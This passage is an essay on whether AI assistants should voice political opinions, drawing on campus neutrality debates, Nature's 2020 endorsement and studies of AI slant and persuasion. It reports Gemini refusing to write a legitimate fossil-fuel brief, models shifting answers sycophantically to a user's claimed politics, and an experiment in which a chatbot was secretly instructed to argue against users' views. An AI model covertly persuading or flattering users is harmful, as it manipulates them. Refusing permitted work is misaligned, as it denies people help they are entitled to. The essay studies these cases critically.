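These incidents show that some administrators have used neutrality to suppress speech that the principle protects, but not how often this happens. Campaigners and journalists collect the worst cases, and nobody counts the fliers that drew no objection. Strictly, speech is chilled when next year's students leave a slogan off the set themselves, not when an administrator removes it. The evidence is thin on whether either neutrality rules or official statements chill speech. Cases of administrators misusing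 neutrality are better documented than cases of official statements silencing anyone, but misuse is also easier to document, because a deleted phrase leaves a record and an unspoken objection usually doesn't.

### Three conditions for chilling

The campus arguments share a mechanism with three conditions:

1. The speaker, or someone behind the speaker, has power over the listener.
2. That person can see that the listener disagrees.
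3. Disagreeing carries a cost, such as a lower mark or a lost contract.

A lecturer on a one-year contract who publicly contradicts her dean meets all three conditions. A tenured professor who does the same meets the first two but has much less to lose. A student who disagrees but says nothing is safe, which is why the mechanism produces silence.

In a private chat with an assistant, the first and third conditions are mostly not met, because the assistant has no power over the user. Visibility is more complicated, because no colleague is listening but the company stores many conversations, and a government might obtain them. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study of Hong Kong's national security law, cites earlier work that found measurable changes in online speech around events that made people feel more watched. A user in a repressive country might therefore say less even to a perfectly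 neutral assistant, and the developer would help that user more by deleting the stored conversations than by removing the assistant's opinions.

An assistant could also discourage speech outside the chat by changing what users think other people believe. People may keep quiet when they expect to be in the minority. For this reason, *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed people active in political forums on Reddit about how far they agreed with a viewpoint and how far they thought most of the forum did. If an assistant leads a user to think that few people share her view of the minimum wage, she may keep it from her friends. A slanted summary of public opinion could have this effect even if the assistant takes no position.

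The conditions are much easier to meet in schools. Suppose a school uses an assistant to mark essays, and its pupils know that the same model favours a higher minimum wage. Because the assistant affects their grades and their essays show where they stand, they may reasonably expect a lower mark for disagreeing. Some will write in favour of a higher minimum wage to protect their grades. A rule against stances would weaken this incentive because pupils would no longer know which view to echo. But it wouldn't make the marking fair. If the model still gives higher marks to one side, the rule only hides the bias from the pupils it hurts, so a school needs to test the marks themselves.

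An employee who asks a company chatbot about unions may assume that a manager can read the exchange and that any opinion the chatbot gives is the company's. If that opinion is hostile to unions, she has a reason to keep her own view to herself, because her employer has power over her. Neutral answers would remove that reason, though she might still avoid the subject if she thinks a manager is reading.

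Hiring is probably the worst case, because an applicant can't easily walk away and often can't stay silent. *Silence and Noise* (2026), a survey about social media, distinguishes people who say nothing from people who post views they don't hold. An automated interviewer that asks about a contentious subject pushes applicants towards stating views they don't hold. They may even ask the consumer version of the same model for its opinion beforehand and prepare answers to match. Most job interviews have no reason to cover policy questions such as the minimum wage, so an employer can avoid much of the problem by keeping politics out of the questions and the scoring.

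All of this is inference from how chilling works on campuses, but an experiment could test it directly. Researchers would record participants' opinions privately, have an assistant state a view, and then ask the participants to write about the subject, some anonymously and some for the assistant to grade. If only those being graded moved towards the assistant's view, that would be evidence of chilling. If both groups moved equally, the assistant would more likely have persuaded them, which raises different concerns.

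### Caution about whole topics

A neutrality rule could also lead an assistant to avoid subjects that the rule allows, as Weber State's administrators did. Suppose raters heavily penalise an answer that takes a side on abortion but tolerate one that changes the subject. Training would then push the model to evade the subject, because discussing it risks a penalty. Developers can also cause the problem more directly with a filter that blocks political words, which is one possible reason for the Google chatbot's refusals about Putin.

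An AI developer can correct excessive caution more easily than a university can. Ohio's legislators can punish a university for a partisan statement, but that threat does not discourage it from cancelling a harmless conference. A developer sets the penalties for both partisanship and evasion, so it can tell raters to mark down evasive answers as much as partisan ones, then test whether the model still explains the abortion debate when asked. This is harder if the developer faces pressure from one direction, as broadcasters said they did under the Fairness Doctrine, a former US rule on covering controversial issues.

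The developer also has to decide whose speech the rule covers. If a user asks an assistant what it thinks about climate policy, the answer is the assistant's own, but the opinions in an Earth Day flier it helps her write are hers. An assistant that removes "environmental justice" from her draft to stay neutral makes the same mistake as the administrators in Utah, and she may not notice, because no one has told her that the phrase broke a rule.

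## Harvard's 2024 report and the argument from expertise

Harvard had no policy on official statements when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The statements its leaders then issued satisfied almost nobody, and the president, Claudine Gay, resigned in January 2024. That April, the university asked eight professors, led by the law professor Noah Feldman and the philosopher Alison Simmons, to work out when it should make official statements. Their Institutional Voice Working Group heard from more than 1,000 people and reported in May. Harvard's leaders accepted the report immediately, as Garber, Manning and colleagues announced in *Institutional Voice*.

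Under the new rule, leaders speak up for the university's core function, which is to provide a setting for research, teaching and open debate. They make no official statements on other public matters. Harvard Magazine's *When Harvard Should—And Shouldn’t—Speak* gives the working group's three main reasons:

- A university damages its credibility when it speaks officially outside its institutional area of expertise, which is "the running of a university".
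- Once leaders get used to making statements, competing groups will press them for more on nearly every issue.
- Official positions can have a chilling effect on members who disagree.

The worry about pressure applies differently to AI. People already ask assistants about every issue, so refusing to take positions won't stop the questions. But a developer whose assistant had a known position on taxes would face lobbying to change it.

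Feldman relied most on the argument from expertise. He told Jameel Jaffer, host of the podcast *War & Speech*, that a president's official opinion doesn't by itself undermine his academic freedom, which had been the Kalven committee's main concern. He argued that people listen to a university because its people know what they are talking about. In his view, Harvard's leaders know how to run a university but have no institutional expertise on the war in Ukraine or the second law of thermodynamics, so anyone who wants to learn about thermodynamics should ask a physicist.

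The working group refused to call its rule neutrality, reasoning that a university is committed to evidence and open debate and has to defend them when they are attacked. Feldman's example was affirmative action in admissions, which Harvard defended before the Supreme Court from 1978 to 2023. He thought the Kalven Report would have forbidden this defense, whereas Harvard's rule allows it because admitting students is part of a university's core function.

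Critics thought he exaggerated the difference. Why Evolution Is True's *Harvard committee apes the University of Chicago, recommends institutional neutrality* (2024) points out that the Kalven Report also rests on the value of free inquiry, and objects that affirmative action is a debatable policy that a university can function without. The economist Rajiv Sethi sided with Harvard on this point, arguing in *Harvard's Institutional Voice* that a university can't be neutral about the merits of policies it has itself chosen. Whether this is called neutrality matters less than the commitment behind it. That commitment carries over easily to AI, since an assistant committed to accuracy can't be neutral between a true claim and a false one.

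### Experts who have to stay silent

Feldman's reasoning works well for a university president commenting on a foreign war, but it is less convincing for a department of economists. Yet under Harvard University's guidance on the rule, the Economics Department should not take a position on tax cuts, and the School of Public Health should not endorse or oppose the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance. Both have plenty of relevant expertise, but Harvard answers that the core function is running a place of learning, whatever subjects a particular school knows about.

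Individual experts may still speak if they make clear that they aren't speaking for Harvard. *Institutional Neutrality Has Gone Too Far* (Mansell, 2024), a student column in the Crimson, gives the example of Mathias Risse, who directs a human rights centre at Harvard. When he commented on the Israel-Hamas war, he specified that he was speaking as a professor.

Feldman told The Harvard Gazette, in *When should Harvard speak out?* (2024), that Harvard "doesn't add to the truth by announcing a single official position". Scholars find things out by testing each other's claims, and an official announcement adds no evidence to what they have found. This is a better argument than ignorance, because it also applies when the university has experts on the subject, as it would if the economists voted on a statement about tax cuts.

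This argument relies on a gap between the institution that speaks and the members who have the expertise. An assistant has no such gap, because the same system has the knowledge and answers the question. The gap returns if a developer's executives choose the assistant's position on tax cuts, since they probably know no more about tax than Harvard's president does. The argument is therefore a good objection to executives choosing an assistant's policy positions, but it leaves open what a model should do with its own knowledge.

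### What models know

The best models know a great deal. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code but got no hints, got the final answer right on 98 percent of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. It would be odd for a developer to say that such a system knows too little to discuss the effects of a tax, although economic forecasts are much harder to check than physics calculations.

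Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics research, after somebody has built a theory and asked the right question of it. Policy is similar in that somebody has to decide which effects of a tax count, and how much, before anyone can add them up.

### A carbon tax of $50 a tonne

Suppose a user asks whether their country should tax carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne. Part of the answer is empirical, such as the tax's effect on prices. If sellers pass on the whole tax, the price of petrol will rise by about 12 cents a litre, because burning a litre releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The price of coal power will rise by about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, because generating a megawatt-hour releases roughly a tonne.

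The effect on emissions is harder to predict, because it depends on how quickly people change their cars and heating, and on whether factories move abroad and keep emitting there. How the burden falls across income groups is also an empirical question. Poorer households usually spend a larger share of their income on energy, while richer ones emit more in total, so the answer depends heavily on what the government does with the money. An assistant should answer all these questions as directly as the evidence allows, with a figure for petrol and a range for emissions.

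Other parts of the answer are value judgments. One is how much weight to give future generations and people in other countries, who would get most of the benefit from one country's emissions cuts. Another is whether it is fair that a coal miner might lose his job over a problem that everyone who uses electricity helped to cause. People also disagree about what liberty requires. Some object to a government using prices to steer how they travel and heat their homes, while others prefer a tax because it leaves them freer than a ban would.

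The discount rate mixes the two kinds of claim. It is the annual percentage by which economists mark down future costs and benefits, and it can decide whether a carbon tax looks worthwhile, because much of the harm from a tonne emitted today comes decades or centuries later. A common formula for it, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, is:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate, and g is an empirical forecast of how fast people's consumption will grow. η reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to someone who is richer. If η is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. δ is how much we discount a harm simply because it comes later, even if its victims are no richer than we are. Some economists estimate δ from how people save. But this measures how patient people are with their own money, and the conclusion that governments should treat future generations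 the same way also requires a value claim.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree on every fact. Both expect consumption to grow by 2 percent a year and believe a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will do $500 of damage 100 years from now. (Real damage is spread over time, but using a single date simplifies the arithmetic.) They even agree that η is 1. Ruth thinks it is wrong to discount a harm because of when its victims are born, so her δ is 0 and her discount rate is 2 percent. Daniel thinks a government owes more to the people it governs now, so he sets δ at 2 percent, which makes his discount rate 4 percent.

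Preventing the damage is worth $69 today at Ruth's rate and $10 at Daniel's. A $50 tax leads people and firms to make cuts that cost them up to $50 a tonne. Ruth thinks all of those cuts are worth making. Daniel thinks any cut that costs more than $10 a tonne is a waste, so he opposes the tax. They could still vote differently after reading the same research on climate economics.

Their neighbour Joan would support the tax, except that she believes it would leave poor households worse off. Suppose the tax costs a poor household $400 a year for 8 tonnes of emissions, and the average household $800 for 16 tonnes. Joan then learns that the government would return the revenue in equal payments of about $800 per household. The poor household would end up about $400 ahead, so Joan should change her mind. If she finds a new objection instead, the burden on the poor probably wasn't her real reason.

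An assistant can help all three without taking a stance. It can tell Joan about the payments and show Ruth and Daniel that their whole disagreement is over δ. But if a user asks what a tonne of emissions costs in today's money and the assistant replies only "$69", it has sided with Ruth in an answer that looks like pure economics. It should at least state the discount rate, and preferably also give the cost at the other rate.

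### Expertise about values

Some arguments about δ are better than others, so it is not just a matter of taste, and there may be experts on values as well. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. Philosophers have an obvious interest in believing this, and they disagree about what the expertise consists of.

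The most basic objection to moral deference is that moral truths are equally open to everyone, so there is nobody to defer to. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, replies that people with equal capacities may still have developed them unequally. He argues that children should defer to their elders on moral questions, and that their elders still have more experience when the children become adults. He imagines a man who can't tell whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel for his poor cousin, who is coming to town for a job interview. The man asks Gina, a friend he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity, and accepts her answer without seeing why it is right.

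Many philosophers find this troubling. Alison Hills, for example, argues that people who defer miss out on moral understanding, which means grasping why the answer is right. Sreenivasan agrees that they miss something valuable but doesn't think this is an objection to deferring. If the cousin's host can't work out the answer himself, his only other options are to guess or do nothing, and neither would give him any understanding.

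This is a good defence of asking Gina about the hotel, but a much weaker one of deferring to anyone about a carbon tax. Sreenivasan requires that the expert be a more reliable judge than the person asking, and that the person asking know this. He also thinks it is much easier to be reliable about generosity alone than about the right thing to do overall, which involves settling conflicts between moral considerations. He expects experts on that to be very scarce. A carbon tax involves many such conflicts, since the interests of people not yet born may conflict with those of today's coal miners.

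There is some evidence that models give good moral advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) cites earlier work by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated a model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a human expert's. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), from Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a human or a model had written them. They were right more often than chance, but less than 75 percent of the time.

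These results measure how people perceive moral advice, and a fluent writer can seem wise without being right. On the other side, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the values models express can change a lot with the wording of a prompt, and that their answers can be inconsistent from one case to the next. A model that gives δ as 0 in one conversation and 2 percent in the next is not a reliable judge of what we owe to future people.

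Developers may well train this inconsistency away, but a model could be consistent and still be wrong. Chandra and colleagues could mark the physics because they had the solutions, but nobody has an agreed set of solutions for ethics. Michael Cholbi, in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), argues that moral experts need to know the correct or best moral theory. If so, someone who thinks only consequences matter and someone who puts rights first would certify different models as experts. A model might have moral knowledge, but its users would have no agreed way to tell, so it would not meet Sreenivasan's requirement that they know its reliability.

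People seem to defer to advice without checking it. Landes and colleagues gave participants everyday dilemmas between helping themselves and helping others, then advice written by a model. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their minds just as much when they thought it came from a model as when they thought it came from a human philosopher. In a second study, participants first watched the model give either sensible or irrelevant advice, and this had no effect on how much its later advice persuaded them. In a third, recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than those with none, although absurd reasons may have made them less persuasive.

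People may be harder to sway on taxes than on small favours. Still, the third study is evidence that explaining its reasoning doesn't make it safe for an assistant to give its opinion on values. On a carbon tax, an assistant would do better to work from the weight that users themselves give to future people.

### Deciding what counts as contested

An assistant that leaves contested values to its users still has to decide which values are contested. Teachers have the same problem, and philosophers of education have argued about it for years. The simplest test is whether people disagree. But some people deny that the Holocaust happened, and a history teacher shouldn't present that as one of two sides. Another test is whether the community has agreed on an answer, as it has on women's right to vote, though a community can agree on something false or unjust.

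Michael Hand proposed the epistemic criterion in 2008 and defended it again in *Revisited* (2026). Under this criterion, a question is controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. Hand argues that teachers should stay neutral on controversial questions and endorse the right answer to the others. He applies the same standard to facts and values, so a value claim such as "slavery is wrong" can be settled even though no experiment confirms it.

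Under this criterion, an assistant discussing the carbon tax should state plainly that burning coal warms the climate. It should present the choice between Ruth's δ and Daniel's as open, because both have reasonable arguments. If a user claims that harm to future people doesn't matter at all, the assistant can say that this is very hard to defend. The distinction between settled and open claims therefore differs from the one between empirical and value claims, since some value claims are settled and some empirical ones, such as how far emissions would fall, are still open.

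Hand's critics mostly think he relies too heavily on one test. Trevor Cooling's *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014) opposes making that test the only way to identify controversial issues. Warnick and Smith's *The Controversy Over Controversies* argues that learning to be rational involves several things at once, so whether a question is settled doesn't determine how to teach it. It proposes "soft-directive" teaching, which is gentler than outright endorsement. Sætra's *Teaching Controversial Issues* (2019) argues that the debate over criteria rests on false assumptions and takes a more pragmatic view.

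This flexibility suits a teacher who knows the class. A developer has to set general rules for strangers, and needs something like Hand's criterion. But then the company's staff decide which views are consistent with reason, and people who mostly agree with each other can easily think a question is settled because they share an opinion on it. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing a list of the questions it treats as settled, with its reasons, so that outsiders can object.

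In February 2024, Google's Gemini notoriously treated a settled question as open. The polling analyst Nate Silver asked it who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. It replied that it was "not possible to say who definitively impacted society more" and that each individual should decide, according to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*. Other users reported similar answers, but the Wall Street Journal couldn't reproduce the exchange the next day on the paid version, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

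Gemini's reply is a case of false balance, which means presenting a question as open when only one answer is reasonable. The model had the relevant facts, since the reply included the millions of deaths that Hitler's actions had led to, but it didn't draw the obvious moral conclusion. A developer that told its model to leave every value claim to the user would in effect be telling it to give answers like this one.

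Gemini also made the opposite mistake. Stratechery reported at the time that Gemini wouldn't write a brief about fossil fuels, though informed people can reasonably argue either side of that subject. Someone preparing the case against a carbon tax might well have wanted such a brief. Telling Gemini to make moral judgments more readily could have fixed its answer about Hitler, but it might also have made refusals like this more common.

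## Nature's 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden and the argument from legitimacy

Harvard's working group expected a university to lose credibility when it speaks officially on matters outside its expertise. The clearest test of that prediction involves the scientific journal Nature. It endorsed Joe Biden on 14 October 2020, about three weeks before the US presidential election, calling him "the nation's best hope" (UnHerd, 2023).

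According to Agence France-Presse's *Scientific journal Nature backs Biden over ‘disastrous’ Trump*, Nature's editors condemned Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic and his attacks on the World Health Organization and American science agencies. These criticisms resemble those the Kalven Report permits when an institution's mission is threatened, and they concern matters that the editors of a science journal know a good deal about. But the editors also criticised Trump for leaving the Iran nuclear deal and praised Biden's record of bipartisan deals in the Senate, subjects on which they had no obvious expertise.

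Scientific American and the Lancet also made their first presidential endorsements that autumn. The New England Journal of Medicine called the country's leaders "dangerously incompetent" but didn't endorse Biden, as Scientific American reported at the time.

### What the endorsement did to trust

In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang tested how people react to learning about the endorsement. In the summer of 2021 he recruited 4,260 American adults online and randomly chose half to read a summary of the editorial, with a screenshot from Nature's website. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. He analysed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Trump.

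Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement reduced trust that Nature was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to roughly the bottom fifth. Their trust that the journal was unbiased fell by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, trust that Nature was well informed rose by 0.11 and trust that it was unbiased rose by 0.05, but only the first change was statistically significant. Trump supporters already trusted Nature less than Biden supporters did, and the endorsement made that gap 2 to 3.5 times as large, depending on the question.

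Zhang also measured behavior by offering participants articles from Nature, the Mayo Clinic or news websites on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19, while the Delta variant was spreading. Of the Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement, 37 percent asked for Nature's article, compared with 23 percent of those who had, even though the journal's politics didn't make its vaccine information any less accurate.

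The endorsement didn't noticeably change participants' views of which candidate was better on COVID-19 or science. This is weaker evidence than it looks about whether the endorsement won votes in 2020, because Zhang ran the experiment nine months after the election, when most people had presumably made up their minds about both men.

Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, though by much less (0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations). In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data without recruiting new participants. They confirmed the loss of trust in Nature but found weaker evidence of a loss of trust in scientists in general. When Zhang showed participants a statement attributed to Nature about the scientific consensus on climate change, Trump supporters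 who had read about the endorsement were about as likely to believe it as those who hadn't.

Zhang questioned people only once, so the effect may have faded within days. His participants also learned about the endorsement from the study, and most Trump supporters may never have heard of it otherwise.

The most important limit on applying this evidence to AI assistants is that Nature endorsed a candidate rather than a policy. Zhang contrasts his results with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who advocated particular policies lost little or no credibility. Recommending a carbon tax may therefore damage a source's credibility much less than endorsing a presidential candidate. But some policies are now so closely tied to one party that people may hear a stance on them as an endorsement.

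### Nature's reply

Nature responded in an editorial in March 2023. Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) quotes the editors as acknowledging that endorsing has drawbacks but that "inaction has costs, too". Given Trump's record, they had judged that "silence was not an option". They promised to speak out sparingly, but to keep doing so when the occasion demanded.

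Semafor's writer, who agreed with many of the editors' criticisms of Trump, objected that the editors had no evidence the endorsement had changed any minds. The Washington Policy Center's *Editors of the journal Nature follow the evidence except when it is* argues that silence is the best option if an endorsement reduces credibility without affecting the election.

This is a strong objection if the editors wanted to influence the result. But they might have thought they had a duty to speak, as someone might sign a petition that is sure to fail. Zhang's experiment can't refute that, but it does show that acting on such a duty can do harm, some of which would have fallen on readers who then ignored the journal's information on vaccines.

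### Trust and the right to influence

The argument from legitimacy has so far been about trust, and it implies that an information source that takes sides will lose part of its audience. Quillette's *The State of Nature* (2023) calls this a strong and simple argument against endorsements by scientific journals, if Zhang's results are accurate and generalise.

The other version, which is about authority, holds that a few unelected companies have no right to steer public opinion, even if everyone trusts them. Suppose an assistant recommends a higher minimum wage, its users trust it completely, and public support for the increase rises by five points. Someone who cares only about trust would have no objection, but someone who cares about authority would find the users' trust alarming because it is the source of the company's influence. Conversely, a Trump supporter could have stopped trusting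 Nature in 2020 and still thought its editors had every right to publish what they liked.

Nobody elects newspaper editors, yet few people deny that newspapers have a right to endorse candidates. So anyone who makes the argument from legitimacy has to explain why AI is different. *AI's Political Architecture*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, suggests some differences: people treat an assistant as an adviser rather than a broadcaster, they can't easily see how it arrived at an answer, and it increasingly acts on their behalf.

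Market concentration is another difference. Hall notes that the Fairness Doctrine rested partly on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and that the US regulator dropped it in 1987 partly because Americans by then had many other sources of news. By the same reasoning, companies would have a stronger claim to build opinionated assistants if users could choose among many. Several participants at a Hoover Institution meeting that Hall convened in March 2025 preferred such a market, despite the risk of echo chambers, to a handful of companies imposing their politics on everyone. But a choice of companies helps only if their models differ, and in 2025 most models seemed to have the same political leaning.

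Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) raises a related worry, that politically biased AI may hinder people from forming opinions independently. Evidence on how much assistants change people's opinions matters a great deal to someone who already thinks concentrated influence over opinion is wrong, but it can't establish that such influence is wrong or how much of it is too much.

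The argument from authority is also a problem for neutral assistants, because their developers still decide which questions are settled and what a balanced answer includes. Hall would base an assistant's default outlook on "the pulse of the American people" rather than on the views of executives or governments. The public has a better claim to decide than executives do, but American opinion has no special authority over users in other countries, and majorities can be wrong about facts.

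### Testing the trust argument on AI

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, worked on the most relevant large study. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Participants said which answer in each pair was more biased, or that both or neither were, and in which direction (Fox Business, *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments in total.

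The questions were mostly about values. Asked whether to keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Participants thought this answer leaned left. They rated a Google model's answer as neutral because it gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states were divided. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left.

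The models differed a good deal, however. OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17 (negative numbers mean a lean towards the Democrats), and participants saw that lean on 27 of the 30 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02 and seemed neutral on 21. When the researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, ranked furthest left, although Musk has often complained about "woke" AI.

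Participants also rated the quality of the answers. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other group did. But both groups, along with independents, gave their highest ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. This is some evidence against the idea that people want an assistant to agree with them, although the ratings don't prove that neutrality was the cause. People may be slower to call an answer biased if they like it, and neutral answers may also be more thorough.

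The researchers partly avoided this problem by instructing models to be neutral and comparing the results. Participants found the new answers less biased and better, and were more willing to trust them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. A neutral default does seem to gain trust, at least in a survey. But the researchers didn't follow people who used an assistant for months, and answers that seem balanced in a survey could become annoying with repetition.

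These models are now old, but the lean probably isn't specific to 2025. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six newer models on three sets of questions, and all six leaned left on every set. It also found that the answers shifted substantially when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. This complicates the argument from trust, because an assistant could keep everyone's trust by telling each side what it wants to hear. If trust were all that mattered, a developer would have no reason to object to this as long as it worked.

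Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured reactions to individual answers. The closest AI equivalent of Zhang's experiment is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), which changed what people believed about the assistant itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on some question, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed the question with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and those given the strongest version also saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

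The strongest warning reduced the average opinion change by 28 percent. Participants who read it wrote more and argued more, and afterwards they were less willing to use AI to challenge their views again. Their trust in chatbots in general fell by 0.10 standard deviations, slightly less than trust in scientists fell in Zhang's experiment. As with the vaccine articles, people became less receptive to information because they thought the source was on the other side.

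But ChatGPT hadn't endorsed anyone, and the researchers' warning was still enough to make people doubt ChatGPT. Politicians who call AI biased may have the same effect. A rule against taking positions gives critics less to quote, but it can't stop them from accusing a company of bias or publicising its chief executive's friendships.

### Whether a neutral assistant deserves the trust

Suppose a model leans left, and its developer trains it never to state an opinion. Conservative users trust it more than they would if they knew about the lean. A critic can say that the developer has won their trust by hiding something they would want to know, and that they could at least correct for the lean if the assistant admitted it.

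Zhang's results give this argument some support. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure there had been one. He takes this as evidence that people were learning something new about the journal and not just reacting to a mention of politics. If so, some of the trust they lost had depended on not knowing the editors' views. The editors presumably preferred Biden before the endorsement, so keeping quiet would have preserved readers' trust without making the editors any less partisan.

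Defenders of reticence can answer that having a view is different from letting it affect your work. We expect judges to have political opinions, and we trust a judge who keeps them out of her rulings. She doesn't deceive anyone by declining to say how she votes. Likewise, an assistant deserves a conservative's trust on school vouchers if it explains the case for them as well as the case against, even if it leans left when forced to choose.

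This answer works only if the lean stays out of the explanations, and people can't reliably judge that from the tone. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, models instructed to be neutral used more words like "balance", "complex" and "sides". A developer could train a model to add such words while leaving its choice of facts as one-sided as before. Users might then trust the model more without having any better reason to.

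Having the assistant state its opinions would be a poor remedy, because a user who learns that it favours a higher minimum wage still doesn't know whether it summarises research on gun control fairly. Developers would help users more by publishing tests of how the model's answers lean on each subject, preferably ones run by outsiders. Hall proposes that companies document when a model defaults to neutrality and when it asserts a conclusion, and that independent groups check these claims. Few users would read such a document, but the assistant could tell anyone who asks what the tests found. Those findings are empirical claims about the assistant, so it could disclose its lean without taking a stance on the minimum wage.

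This kind of candour might still lose the developer some trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison told another group only that ChatGPT might have biases, without saying in which direction, and that AI companies try to correct them. ChatGPT persuaded this group more than it persuaded the people who read that it favoured the other party. A developer that cares only about keeping users' trust will therefore prefer the vague disclaimer, even if its own tests show a clear lean to the left, which a conservative needs to know about when deciding how far to rely on the assistant.

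## Experiments on assistants that argue for a side

How much an assistant's politics matter depends partly on whether it can change anyone's mind. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, but in different situations, which makes the results easy to misread. In some experiments a model follows an instruction to persuade, and in others its answers have a slant that the user may not notice. Researchers have paid much less attention to an assistant that gives its view once because the user asked, even though this is what a rule against taking positions would most obviously prevent.

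### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The newest experiment is also the closest to ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the participants into groups for another eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used the chatbot without that instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to finish with a single conversation with another chatbot, which tried to change their minds about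 UBI.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. On that measure, the hidden persuasion shifted 1 percent of votes and the single conversation shifted 21 percent. The 1 percent estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be zero.

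One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 percent of its conversations with the hidden-persuasion group, and four in ten of those users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics halfway through to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations among people the message did reach, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings didn't move further. A passing mention may also be weak. The sentences naming UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

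Users in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried hidden persuasion would risk losing customers while gaining very little influence.

The experiment could overstate or understate how much a company could persuade users. Few Americans have firm opinions on UBI, so the researchers expect smaller effects on more partisan issues. On the other hand, they kept the instruction mild and didn't train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content. The effect of the hidden persuasion was so small that the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so we don't know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

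### Models told to persuade

Other experiments have also found large effects from a single persuasive conversation. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

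In these experiments, giving the model personal information about people so it could tailor its arguments to them made it less than half a point more persuasive, though people often worry about such tailoring. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, which was about the same size. The difference presumably came from the later stages of training, where developers also shape how a model handles politics.

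Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds but changed candidate preferences more than video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real political settings.

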